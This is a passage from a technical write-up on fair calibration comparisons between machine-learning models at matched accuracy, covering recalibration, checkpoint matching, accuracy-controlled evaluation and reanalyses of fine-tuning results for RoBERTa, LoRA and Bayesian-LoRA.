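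The target must be an accuracy that every method reaches, so the analyst often degrades the most accurate method and then evaluates a model that nobody would deploy. This usually changes more than the model's accuracy. Confidence tends to grow during training, so an early checkpoint is typically less confident as well as less accurate. Comparing it without recalibrating it brings back the difference in confidence level that recalibration was meant to remove.

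Simple arithmetic can sometimes explain a raw calibration lead without any matching. Zhang and colleagues also trained on QQP, a set of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, and tested on MRPC, another paraphrase dataset. The private model looked slightly better calibrated there, with an ECE of 25.2 points against 26.4 for the non-private model, but it was also 2.2 points more accurate (74.8% against 72.6%). If both models were overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so mean confidence was almost exactly 100% for the private model and about 99% for the non-private one. In that case the private model was the more confident of the two, and its lower ECE came from its higher accuracy.

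### Calibration curves

An analyst can plot ECE against classification error for many versions of each method instead of choosing one matched pair. If one method's curve lies below another's over the range of error they share, the first method is better calibrated at equal accuracy. If both methods' points fall on one curve, the apparent calibration advantage comes from a difference in accuracy.

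Minderer and colleagues found that, after temperature scaling, vision transformers had a lower ECE at any given accuracy than BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large image collections. Changing the size of a BiT model moved it along BiT's own curve of ECE against accuracy, but never onto the transformers' curve. Changing the amount of pretraining data did not close the gap either. For the smallest BiT network, ECE was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points after pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Longer pretraining made models more accurate and slightly worse calibrated, which again moved them along the curve.

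The same distinction is useful for fine-tuning. A stronger penalty or an earlier stop may only trade accuracy for calibration, in which case full fine-tuning could reach the same accuracy and ECE with different settings. A method improves on full fine-tuning when it reaches combinations of the two that full fine-tuning can't reach at any setting.

For some families, a power law fitted the relation well:

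$$\text{ECE} = a \cdot (\text{classification error})^{k}$$

The constants a and k describe the whole family, and a bootstrap gives an interval for the fit. Minderer and colleagues fitted each curve across many models and test sets, so it mixes the effect of a better model with that of easier data. They also point out that some correlation between classification error and calibration error is unavoidable, because random noise in a model's predictions raises both.

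Plotting curves for four fine-tuning methods at five strengths with three seeds each requires 60 training runs. The curves are also unreliable outside the range of accuracy where the methods overlap. Zhang and colleagues trained private models with different privacy budgets (a looser budget permits higher accuracy) and found that ECE was linear in accuracy. The non-private model's ECE was far below this line, but no private model was as accurate, so the comparison depends on the line staying straight at higher accuracy. The comparison supports their checkpoint experiment but would be weak evidence alone.

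### Regressing calibration on error

When there are many models but no natural curve for each method, regression can adjust for accuracy. The straight line that Minderer and colleagues fitted has the form

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i$$

where x_i is the classification error of model i and y_i is its log loss or Brier score. The residual, y_i − (β₀ + β₁x_i), is negative when a model scores better than its accuracy predicts. The relations between model families were especially clear in the residuals and largely agreed with the ECE results.

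They did not regress ECE itself, and doing so requires care. The number of bins can reverse the slope of ECE against error, so the residuals would depend on the bins too. Log loss and the Brier score need no bins, but they also improve with refinement, so a method can have a good residual with no change in calibration.

Regression also needs far more models than a typical fine-tuning paper has. For example, if methods A, B and C have OOD errors of 30, 24 and 30 points and ECEs of 12, 6 and 6, the fitted line has a slope of 0.5 and the residuals are +3, 0 and −3. But B's residual would be zero at any ECE, because B is the only method with an error of 24 and so the line always passes through it. It is better to fit the line to many runs of full fine-tuning that cover a range of errors, then measure how far each of the other methods lies from that line.

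Even with many models, the slope reflects everything that changes along with accuracy. If more accurate models also estimate more reliably whether their answers are correct, the regression attributes that improvement to accuracy and subtracts it.

### In-domain or OOD accuracy

The analyst still has to decide which accuracy to hold fixed. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) held in-distribution (ID) performance fixed and asked whether deep ensembles do better under shift than single networks with the same ID performance. For reference, they tested networks on both ID and shifted data, including 137 trained on CIFAR-10, covering 32 architectures, and 78 trained on ImageNet. For single networks, ID performance closely predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. An ensemble would have "effective robustness" if it did better on OOD data than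 this relationship predicts.

For ensembles of four networks, out-of-distribution accuracy, log loss, Brier score and calibration error all followed the same relation to in-distribution performance as for single networks. The ensembles improved on their members, but a larger single network could provide the same improvement.

Matching ID accuracy is useful for choosing between two methods that look equally good on the data available for testing. It does not isolate calibration, because the OOD accuracies can still differ. A and B both get 90% of ID examples right, so matching them on ID accuracy leaves B's entire OOD lead in place. Small ID differences can also become large OOD differences. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the private and non-private models trained on MNLI were 3.6 points apart in domain but 14.9 points apart on HANS (52.0% against 66.8%), a test set for detecting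 reliance on superficial cues in sentence structure.

To test whether a method is better calibrated under shift for reasons other than its accuracy, a comparison should match methods on out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Their in-distribution (ID) accuracies can still differ, and this can affect their calibration under shift. Suppose two recalibrated methods are both 70% accurate on OOD data, but one is 90% accurate on ID data and the other 86%. If each method's mean confidence roughly equals its accuracy on ID data and falls by 10 points under shift, their OOD confidences are about 80% and 76%, which exceed their accuracy by 10 and 6 points. The second method does have a smaller gap on the OOD data, but only because it is less accurate on ID data. A comparison at equal OOD accuracy should therefore always report ID accuracy as well.

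### Accuracy-controlled evaluation

All these controls need several versions of each model, or many models. Yang and colleagues propose a framework called accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), which has three views and works with a single pair of finished models and their answers to the same questions.

The instance-aligned view keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so their accuracies on this subset are identical. ECE or the Brier score is then computed on the subset. Yang and colleagues are especially interested in the questions both models got wrong. If the stronger model is more confident than the weaker one on these questions, its lower overall ECE hides greater overconfidence on them.

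The distribution-aligned view keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's predictions so that its accuracy falls to that of the other model. With accuracies a_A > a_B, each prediction of model A gets the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} a_B/a_A & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2pt] (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The right answers then have a total share of a_A × a_B/a_A = a_B, as intended. Bin sizes, accuracies and mean confidences are all computed with the weights. Yang and colleagues prefer weighting to discarding right answers at random, which adds noise and wastes data.

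The candidate-aligned view changes the task by pooling both models' answers to each question and asking each model how likely every pooled answer is to be correct. Both models then judge the same right and wrong answers, although the better judge will still tend to have the lower ECE. The pooling can also reveal a model's bias towards its own answers.

Two sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, tested on the factual questions in TriviaQA, show how the views can lead to different conclusions. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 41.4% of questions correctly, and the 72-billion-parameter model answered 71.7% correctly. The confidence scores are percentages the models gave in their own output.

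| View | ECE, 7 billion | ECE, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 32.8 | 20.6 |
| Distribution-aligned | 32.8 | 40.0 |
| Instance-aligned | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| Candidate-aligned | 28.4 | 18.6 |

Reweighting, which gives the larger model's right answers a weight of 0.58 and its wrong ones 2.07, turns its 12-point lead into a 7-point deficit. The two models are nearly level on the instance-aligned subset, which contains 1,003 of the 1,500 questions. The accuracies imply that about 476 of the 497 excluded questions were ones only the larger model got right.

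The full study compares model sizes and reasoning modes, not fine-tuning methods. Three pairs differ in size (from Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS), and five compare the same model with more and less reasoning (Qwen3 at three sizes and GPT-OSS at two). The study tests factual knowledge with FreshQA (600 questions) and TriviaQA (1,500), and reasoning with GPQA Diamond (198), LiveBench (200) and MMLU-Pro (2,841). It measures confidence in three ways. One is a percentage stated by the model. Another is P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. The last is self-consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the first answer.

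In the raw comparisons, the accuracy gap and the ECE gap had a correlation of −0.67, which weakened most in the instance-aligned and distribution-aligned views. Rankings often reversed. For pairs that differ in size, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53% depending on the confidence score, the metric and the view. For reasoning modes, it reached 65% with self-consistency in the candidate-aligned view. The next table gives the share of ECE comparisons that reversed, pooled over all eight pairs. Each knowledge figure covers 16 comparisons, and each reasoning figure covers 24.

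| Confidence score | Questions | Distribution-aligned | Instance-aligned | Candidate-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Knowledge | 43.8 | 50.0 | 18.8 |
| Stated percentage | Reasoning | 58.3 | 62.5 | 33.3 |
| P(True) | Knowledge | 37.5 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| P(True) | Reasoning | 54.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Self-consistency | Knowledge | 6.2 | 18.8 | 56.2 |
| Self-consistency | Reasoning | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

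In 79.2% of the 120 combinations of pair, question set and confidence score, the distribution-aligned and instance-aligned views agreed on whether the raw ECE ranking reversed. In 28.3%, the ranking did not reverse under any view. Yang and colleagues recommend the distribution-aligned view as the default, the instance-aligned view as a check and the candidate-aligned view as a diagnostic.

Sampling noise explains part of the reversal count. Over both metrics and all three views, 265 of 720 comparisons reversed, and 122 of those reversals persisted in at least 95% of bootstrap samples. ECE reversed in at least one view for 86 of the 120 combinations, but for only 31 under a stricter test that required the intervals for both the raw and aligned differences to exclude zero.

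Reversals were also much rarer when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 points. Above 10 points, the rate was higher but did not keep rising with the gap. Fine-tuning methods applied to one pretrained model usually differ by less than 10 points, so the headline reversal rates probably overstate how often accuracy differences alone would reverse a ranking of these methods.

### Reweighting a perfectly calibrated model

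Reweighting predictions by outcome can raise the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model. For example, a model that is 80% accurate and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of zero. To compare it with a model that is 60% accurate, the distribution-aligned view weights the first model's right answers by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and its wrong answers by 0.4/0.2 = 2. Out of 100 predictions, the 80 right ones now count as 60 and the 20 wrong ones as 40. The weighted accuracy is 0.6 but the confidence is still 0.8, so the ECE is 0.2.

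Constant confidence isn't the cause. Reweighting multiplies the odds of a right answer at every confidence level by the same factor:

$$\frac{a_B/(1-a_B)}{a_A/(1-a_A)} = \frac{0.6/0.4}{0.8/0.2} = 0.375$$

A calibrated model that gives half its answers a confidence of 0.95 and half 0.65 is also 80% accurate. After reweighting, its accuracies at those levels are 0.88 and 0.41, and its ECE is 0.17. Reweighting any calibrated model to a lower accuracy will make it appear overconfident.

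The effect can also produce a false ranking. Suppose the model with 60% accuracy has a constant confidence of 0.75. Its ECE is 0.15 and the calibrated model's is zero, but in the distribution-aligned view the values are 0.15 and 0.2, so the calibrated model wrongly appears worse calibrated.

The same problem occurs when both models are calibrated. Suppose the strong model has 80% accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.8, the weak model has 60% accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.6, and the strong model is right on every example the weak model gets right.

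| Comparison | ECE, strong model | ECE, weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 0 |
| Reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reweighted to 80% accuracy | 0 | 0.20 |
| Instance-aligned (75% accuracy) | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The right verdict is a tie. Reweighting favours whichever model keeps its own accuracy, and the instance-aligned comparison favours the strong model because its confidence happens to be closer to the accuracy on the shared subset.

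Calibration concerns how often answers are right at a given confidence. Reweighting answers by whether they are right keeps the distribution of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers, and recomputes everything else for a different mix of the two. The distribution-aligned view therefore compares how confident the methods are when they are right and when they are wrong, which is not calibration.

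Yang and colleagues' case for that comparison is reasonable. They want to know whether a stronger model has a lower ECE because it judges its own answers better or only because it gets more of them right, and confidence given the outcome is directly relevant to this. The method also gives a sensible result for A and B, whose confidences are identical. When B is reweighted to 70% accuracy, its ECE is 12 points, the same as A's. Yang and colleagues present ACE as a companion to raw metrics and advise reading them together.

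The justification for the weights is an analogy with causal inference, where researchers reweight patients so that treated and untreated groups have similar backgrounds. The choice of model corresponds to the treatment, and correctness corresponds to the background variable. The second correspondence is weak because a patient's background precedes the treatment, while a model's correctness results from the model and is also one of the two quantities that calibration compares. The method also assumes that confidence among right answers, and among wrong ones, would stay comparable if accuracy changed. This is false for a well-calibrated model facing harder questions, because it would become less confident as it made more mistakes.

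The distortion from reweighting is smaller for fine-tuning methods, but so are the differences in ECE being compared. If two methods differ by 3 points of accuracy, reweighting can add as much as 3 points to the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model. Checkpoint matching is the better choice when checkpoints are available, because it leaves each model's predictions unchanged. When only the final models are available, distribution-aligned ECE can show how much of a raw ECE lead depends on accuracy, though it does not measure calibration error.

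### Why a fair comparison needs both controls

Recalibration and accuracy matching act on different parts of the OOD gap. Recalibration removes the part already present in domain, but it does not remove a difference in OOD accuracy. Accuracy matching does not change a model's overall confidence, so a method that lowers confidence everywhere during training keeps its advantage.

The invented methods need both. Suppose that a less fully trained version of B gets 70% of OOD answers right, with its ID accuracy and its confidences unchanged. The OOD gaps, in points, are then:

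| Control | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Accuracy matching only | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| In-domain recalibration only | 9.6 | 3.6 | 12.2 |
| Both | 9.6 | 9.6 | 12.2 |

Method C would look best if we only matched accuracy, and method B would look best if we only recalibrated. When we do both, A and B tie and C is worst.

The private models provide a partial real example. Their excess ECE persisted at matched accuracy, so lower accuracy did not cause it. Private temperature scaling on held-out MNLI data cut the private model's SciTail ECE from 21.7 to 11.7 points, within the range of the non-private models in the earlier table. Much of the excess ECE that remained at matched accuracy therefore came from the model's overall level of confidence. However, Zhang and colleagues do not report results for temperature-scaled non-private models, which might also have improved.

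Recalibration should come before accuracy matching. Each candidate checkpoint needs its own temperature, since one fitted at the final epoch would usually be too high for an earlier checkpoint. The analyst should fit these temperatures on held-out ID data before looking at OOD accuracy. Matching then selects among models that are already comparable in domain. Temperature scaling doesn't change a model's answers, so it doesn't affect the accuracy match.

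Flexible recalibration methods can change a model's accuracy. When Chidambaram and Ge recalibrated their vision transformer with histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.0%. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores, lowered it to 83.8%. An analyst who uses either method has to recalibrate before matching models on accuracy, because recalibration can change the accuracies being matched.

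Whether temperature scaling comes before or after the comparison also matters for curves and regressions. In Minderer and colleagues' plots of ECE against error, several image model families overlapped before scaling. After scaling, the families separated and the trend within each became consistent. A line fitted to the unscaled models would have mixed the effect of accuracy with confidence differences that a single parameter removes.

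Fitting the temperature after reweighting would produce an error that is hard to notice. If a calibrated model is reweighted to 60% accuracy, a temperature fitted to the weighted predictions lowers its confidence from 0.8 to 0.6. The weighted ECE becomes zero, but the model would be 20 points underconfident on its actual predictions. The temperature should be fitted on unweighted ID data, with weights applied only when computing the OOD metric.

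Neither control detects a loss of refinement, and even mean replacement would pass both. A comparison at equal accuracy therefore still needs AUROC or full log loss alongside ECE. These metrics are easier to interpret here than in a raw comparison, because when two recalibrated models have the same accuracy, a difference in log loss can't come from one of them getting more answers right.

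## Language models: which advantages survive

Most papers on fine-tuned language models report accuracy and ECE for the models as trained. Few recalibrate every method, and fewer still compare methods at matched accuracy. Even so, their tables often allow a rough check, because accuracy and ECE together limit what a model's average confidence can be.

### BERT and RoBERTa with in-domain temperatures

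Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, set up three pairs of datasets that later papers reused. The first pair is SNLI and MNLI. In the second, models train on QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora, and are tested on TwitterPPDB, where two tweets count as paraphrases if they share a link. In the third, models train on SWAG, which asks for the most plausible of four continuations of a situation, and are tested on HellaSWAG, a harder version that exploits statistical biases in pretrained models. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned RoBERTa and BERT, an earlier model that also learned by filling in masked words. Each ECE uses ten bins and is averaged over five runs.

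They also trained two small networks that had no comparable pretraining, and concluded that pretrained models are generally both more accurate and better calibrated. On MNLI, one of these networks had 60.9% accuracy and an ECE of 12.8 points, while RoBERTa had 78.8% and 3.6. If both were overconfident in every bin, RoBERTa's average confidence was higher, at 82.4% against 73.7%, and its lower ECE came entirely from its higher accuracy. On HellaSWAG, the other small network had an ECE of 40.4 points and RoBERTa 11.9, but only 9.2 points of the difference came from RoBERTa's higher accuracy, and the remaining 19.2 came from its lower confidence.

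Desai and Durrett then fitted a temperature for each model on held-out ID data and applied it to the OOD test sets. They did this for both ordinary training and label smoothing.

| Model and training | MNLI, as trained | MNLI, ID temperature | TwitterPPDB, as trained | TwitterPPDB, ID temperature | HellaSWAG, as trained | HellaSWAG, ID temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 7.03 | 3.61 | 8.51 | 7.15 | 12.62 | 12.83 |
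| BERT, label smoothing | 3.74 | 4.05 | 6.30 | 5.78 | 5.73 | 5.34 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 3.62 | 1.46 | 9.55 | 7.86 | 11.93 | 11.22 |
| RoBERTa, label smoothing | 4.50 | 5.93 | 8.91 | 5.31 | 2.14 | 2.23 |

For ordinary RoBERTa, the ID temperature removed 60% of the ECE on MNLI, 18% on TwitterPPDB and 6% on HellaSWAG. The reductions differ because the ID temperature was close to the oracle temperature, the best one for the OOD data, only on MNLI. The ID temperatures were 1.16, 1.39 and 1.10 for the three tasks, and the oracle temperatures were 1.25, 2.79 and 2.77.

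For BERT on MNLI, label smoothing led ordinary training by 3.3 points before scaling and trailed it by 0.4 points after. With about 4,900 test examples, a 0.4-point gap is too small to show that ordinary training is better, but label smoothing's lead is gone.

On HellaSWAG, label smoothing kept a 9-point lead for RoBERTa, but the control did not work properly. Fitting a temperature on ID data should lower ID ECE, but for label-smoothed models it raised ID ECE in all six cases, including from 8.8 to 11.4 points for RoBERTa on SWAG. These models therefore still had 8 to 11 points of ID ECE, which recalibration was supposed to remove, when they were tested on OOD data.

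With RoBERTa, most of label smoothing's calibration lead on HellaSWAG seems to come from lower confidence on both datasets rather than a larger drop under the shift. Desai and Durrett don't report accuracies for label-smoothed models, so this estimate assumes they equal those of ordinary training, 82.5% on SWAG and 41.7% on HellaSWAG. It also assumes that the label-smoothed model was underconfident on SWAG and slightly overconfident on HellaSWAG, and that within each dataset, every bin erred in the same direction. Under these assumptions, its mean confidence fell from 73.6% to 43.8%, a drop of 29.8 points, while ordinary training's fell from 84.2% to 53.6%, a drop of 30.6 points. Because the drops were almost equal, label smoothing ended with lower confidence only because it started with lower confidence, as did the invented method C.

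*On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (2021) found that post-hoc calibration reduced in-domain calibration error for models of every size, but that larger models and label smoothing did better out of domain. Larger models are usually more accurate too, so some of their out-of-domain calibration advantage may be an arithmetic result of that accuracy.

### Seven methods that preserve pretrained features

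He and colleagues used the same three tasks, data splits and number of bins to test whether preserving pretrained features improves calibration. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for three epochs and averaged five runs per method. As a second baseline, they copied Desai and Durrett's as-trained RoBERTa results into their table, but not the temperature-scaled results.

Their own proposal is joint learning, which keeps training the model to fill in masked words while it learns the classification task. One version masks words in the task's own text. The other uses Wikipedia text and trains the model to match the original model's predictions for the masked words. The next table gives OOD results, and its second row adds the temperature-scaled baseline that the original comparison left out.

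| Method | MNLI accuracy | MNLI ECE | TwitterPPDB accuracy | TwitterPPDB ECE | HellaSWAG accuracy | HellaSWAG ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.87 | 4.06 | 86.15 | 10.09 | 42.99 | 8.80 |
| Full fine-tuning with ID temperature (Desai and Durrett) | 78.79 | 1.46 | 86.72 | 7.86 | 41.68 | 11.22 |
| Adapters | 79.17 | 1.98 | 85.63 | 9.84 | 43.94 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 77.52 | 1.70 | 85.51 | 8.55 | 43.17 | 4.38 |
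| Prefix tuning | 76.09 | 1.53 | 85.26 | 8.02 | 42.86 | 5.76 |
| Weight decay towards pretrained weights | 78.35 | 0.87 | 85.28 | 8.01 | 42.73 | 8.21 |
| Mixout | 78.82 | 1.14 | 83.69 | 5.75 | 45.15 | 7.52 |
| Joint learning, task text | 79.85 | 1.26 | 86.67 | 6.49 | 43.75 | 7.64 |
| Joint learning, Wikipedia text | 79.36 | 1.20 | 86.50 | 1.27 | 44.78 | 5.23 |

On MNLI, all seven methods have a lower ECE than unscaled full fine-tuning, but none is more accurate, so higher accuracy can't explain any of these calibration gains.

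Joint learning on task text happens to match the accuracy of full fine-tuning to within 0.1 points on both SNLI and MNLI, but its ECE is 1.5 points lower on SNLI and 2.8 points lower on MNLI. The lower ECE therefore comes from a difference in confidence.

Fitting a temperature also changes confidence, and on MNLI it gives most of the same calibration improvement. Full fine-tuning with temperature scaling has an ECE of 1.46, lower than adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning without scaling. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of experiments differ in details such as the learning rate schedule and gradient clipping. But the recalibrated baseline's ECE is 2.6 points lower than that of the baseline the methods were judged against.

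The differences that remain on MNLI are close to the noise floor. For a test set of 4,907 examples, the noise-floor formula gives an average ECE of 1.0 points for a perfectly calibrated model that is about 82% accurate, with half of its confidences above 0.9 and the rest spread over the lower bins. Weight decay towards the pretrained weights, with an ECE of 0.87, is already at this floor. Averaging five runs doesn't lower the floor, so the figures between 0.87 and 1.7 aren't enough to rank the methods.

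### What recalibration would leave

He and colleagues did not fit a separate temperature for each method, but their ID results can be used to estimate the effect of recalibration. The OOD signed gap after recalibration is roughly the original OOD gap minus the original ID gap. This is only approximate because one temperature shifts ID and OOD confidence by slightly different amounts. Desai and Durrett measured OOD ECE after recalibration, so their results can be used to test the estimate. For RoBERTa, subtracting ID ECE from OOD ECE predicts 1.7, 7.2 and 10.2 points on the three OOD sets, and the measured values were 1.5, 7.9 and 11.2. For BERT, the predictions miss by 0.9, 1.4 and 2.7 points.

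ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model with an ID ECE of 1.3 points may be overconfident by 1.3, underconfident by 1.3 or anything in between. Therefore, if it is overconfident on the OOD data, its recalibrated OOD gap lies between its OOD ECE minus its ID ECE and the sum of the two. For full fine-tuning, the ID error is fairly clearly overconfidence, because RoBERTa's ID temperatures were all above 1. The next table applies these bounds to each method, in points.

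| Method | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Adapters | 0.7 to 3.3 | 8.5 to 11.2 | 7.9 to 14.4 |
| LoRA | 0.4 to 3.0 | 7.5 to 9.6 | −0.7 to 9.5 |
| Prefix tuning | −0.2 to 3.2 | 6.6 to 9.5 | 1.6 to 10.0 |
| Weight decay towards pretrained weights | −0.8 to 2.6 | 6.8 to 9.3 | 6.9 to 9.5 |
| Mixout | −0.6 to 2.8 | 4.6 to 6.9 | 6.7 to 8.3 |
| Joint learning, task text | 0.6 to 1.9 | 5.9 to 7.1 | 6.7 to 8.6 |
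| Joint learning, Wikipedia text | 0.1 to 2.3 | 0.4 to 2.2 | 3.3 to 7.2 |

On MNLI, every range includes the full fine-tuning figure or comes within a tenth of a point of it. The raw leads of 2 to 3 points shrink to differences that can't be distinguished from zero using the published numbers.

LoRA's 1.5-point lead on TwitterPPDB also disappears. Its in-domain ECE was 1.05 points against 2.44 for full fine-tuning, so it already had a 1.4-point lead before the shift. If both models were overconfident in every bin, LoRA's mean confidence rose from 89.6% on Quora questions to 94.1% on tweets while its accuracy fell by 3 points, and full fine-tuning's confidence rose from 93.7% to 96.2%. Neither model's confidence moved in the right direction. Adapters led by only 0.3 points as trained, and their whole range lies above the estimate for full fine-tuning, although the gap at the lower end of the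 range is smaller than the estimate's likely error.

On HellaSWAG, LoRA's OOD ECE was half that of full fine-tuning (4.38 against 8.80), but its ID ECE on SWAG was nearly four times as high (5.12 against 1.38). LoRA would produce this pattern if it were less confident on both datasets. If it was underconfident by 5.1 points on SWAG and overconfident by 4.4 on HellaSWAG, recalibrating on SWAG would leave it about 9.5 points overconfident on HellaSWAG, worse than full fine-tuning's 7.4. If it was instead overconfident on SWAG, its confidence must have fallen by more than its accuracy, which fell 37 points. That is possible, but shifts this severe usually make models more overconfident, so underconfidence on SWAG is more likely. Reporting the signed gap between confidence and accuracy alongside ECE would show which explanation is correct.

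Mixout's calibration lead on TwitterPPDB seems to survive partly. Its ECE range lies below the figure for full fine-tuning, and the lead didn't come from higher accuracy, since Mixout was 2.5 points less accurate. Its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points in accuracy and 1.2 in ECE.

### The strongest result and how its settings were chosen

Joint learning on Wikipedia text is the clearest exception to this pattern. On TwitterPPDB it had an ECE of 1.3 points at 86.5% accuracy, against 10.1 at 86.2% for full fine-tuning and 7.9 at 86.7% for full fine-tuning with an ID temperature. Most of its calibration advantage therefore remains at nearly equal accuracy and after temperature scaling. A single temperature also couldn't match joint learning's ECE of below 1.3 points on both Quora questions and tweets. The best temperature for fully fine-tuned RoBERTa was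 1.39 on the questions and 2.79 on the tweets, so a temperature that suits the tweets would make the model badly underconfident on the questions.

The way He and colleagues chose hyperparameters weakens this evidence. For adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning, they picked the learning rate with the best ID validation accuracy. They used one fixed learning rate for full fine-tuning. For joint learning, they searched on both ID and OOD validation sets, trying eight weights for the masked-word loss, six strengths for a further penalty and six masking rates, along with batch sizes and text lengths. OOD labels therefore helped select the winning configuration. The test examples were separate, but the result is closer to one obtained with an oracle temperature than to ordinary OOD performance. A search on ID data alone would show how much of the 8.8-point lead comes from the method.

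Joint learning adds a penalty on the length of the vector that represents each input just before the classifier. Shorter vectors produce smaller logits, and dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 has a similar effect. He and colleagues, who introduced joint learning, write that the penalty acts much like a temperature fitted on ID validation data, and that a large penalty makes the model underconfident. They tuned the strength of the penalty but did not apply temperature scaling to the baselines.

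The paper argues that temperature scaling is not enough to calibrate fine-tuned models both in and out of domain. The results on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG support this, since a temperature fitted on in-domain data leaves 8 to 11 points of calibration error there. The paper adds that neither temperature scaling nor early stopping can fix the near-total confidence of fine-tuned models on encyclopedia text. Temperature scaling still matters as a control, because on MNLI it removes most of the difference that the paper attributes to preserved features.

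Evidence for the mechanism is mixed. As their hypothesis predicts, when He and colleagues increased the weight of the masked-word loss, the model's internal features stayed closer to the pretrained ones and its ECE fell, until the weight became so large that accuracy suffered. But preserving pretrained features is not the only way to get these gains. Their table also includes results for Mixup, copied from an earlier paper. Mixup trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples and their labels, and does nothing to keep the model near its pretrained weights. Its ECE was 1.4 points on MNLI, 4.0 on TwitterPPDB and 1.9 on HellaSWAG, lower than that of LoRA, adapters or Mixout on the last two.

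The main table reports accuracy and ECE but not log loss or AUROC, so it can't show whether a method's lower ECE came with worse refinement. On the first two tasks, joint learning took twice as long to train as full fine-tuning, and Mixout took 2.4 times as long.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning in 2026

Four papers from 2026 revisit the calibration of LoRA or its variants. Only one measures ECE on shifted data, and none both fits a separate ID temperature for each method and compares OOD calibration at equal accuracy.

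*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Training and test data come from the same tasks, so the results don't directly measure OOD calibration, and the comparison uses probabilities as trained. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, LoRA's ECE was 3.6 points against 7.2 for full fine-tuning. LoRA was only 0.4 points more accurate, so accuracy accounts for little of the difference. Full fine-tuning had the lower ECE on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and RTE, a small entailment task, by 1.1 and 2.0 points. Both differences are smaller than the spread between runs of full fine-tuning (1.7 and 4.5 points). The paper concludes that LoRA's effect on calibration depends on the task.

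Their method uses a small network to generate LoRA's thin matrices for every layer. They argue that freezing half of these matrices at random values improves calibration at some cost in accuracy. That holds for only one of their two generators. With the other, freezing raised ECE from 11.6 to 13.0 points on one task and from 3.7 to 4.7 on another, and lowered accuracy. Without fitted temperatures, even the favourable result may only reflect lower overall confidence.

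A second paper seems to contradict the view that LoRA helps. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) studied how models learn sentence pairs on which human annotators disagree. In a side analysis with one random seed, fully fine-tuned RoBERTa had an ECE of 1.8 points, compared with about 15 for two LoRA versions.

ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so these figures can't describe the paper's validation examples. The fully fine-tuned model had a mean confidence of 96% and an ECE of 1.8, which requires an accuracy of at least 94.2%, but its validation accuracy for the same seed was 66.7%. The LoRA figures don't fit either, since mean confidences of 76% and 80% with validation accuracies of 54% and 61% would imply ECEs of at least 19 points. Steele tracked losses on training examples, so the calibration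 figures probably come from those too. A low ECE there mostly means that the model had learned its training answers. If the models were about as confident on the validation examples, full fine-tuning would have the worst calibration of the three, with an ECE of at least 29 points.

Steele's LoRA models were probably also undertrained. The paper used a learning rate of 0.00002 for every method to isolate the effect of LoRA's limited capacity. When He and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for LoRA on SNLI, they chose one ten times as high. Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning depend heavily on such choices. An undertrained model can be both less accurate and less confident.

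### Bayesian LoRA under small and large shifts

Ordinary LoRA learns one correction to the pretrained weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a probability distribution over corrections. At test time, the model draws several corrections and averages the resulting probabilities. The highest probability in the averaged prediction is never above the average of the individual draws' highest probabilities, so averaging cannot raise mean confidence. Some of any reduction in overconfidence will therefore come from a general lowering of confidence, which temperature scaling could also provide.

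Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested it on two other sets of science questions (ARC-C and ARC-E) as small shifts, and on computer science, engineering, law and health questions from the MMLU benchmark as large ones. The results are averages over three seeds with 15 bins. Their temperature-scaled LoRA baseline makes this the most informative of the four papers.

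| Test set | LoRA accuracy | LoRA ECE | Scaled LoRA accuracy | Scaled LoRA ECE | Bayesian-LoRA accuracy | Bayesian-LoRA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA (ID) | 77.7 | 9.8 | 77.7 | 7.2 | 81.6 | 5.7 |
| ARC-C | 67.9 | 22.2 | 68.0 | 9.4 | 69.5 | 8.1 |
| ARC-E | 77.7 | 15.8 | 76.7 | 6.3 | 78.9 | 5.2 |
| Computer science | 42.0 | 34.2 | 43.5 | 16.4 | 46.3 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 38.4 | 44.4 | 16.1 | 37.5 | 20.4 |
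| Law | 37.4 | 35.2 | 37.4 | 22.7 | 37.9 | 16.5 |
| Health | 48.3 | 34.2 | 47.7 | 17.4 | 50.6 | 12.9 |

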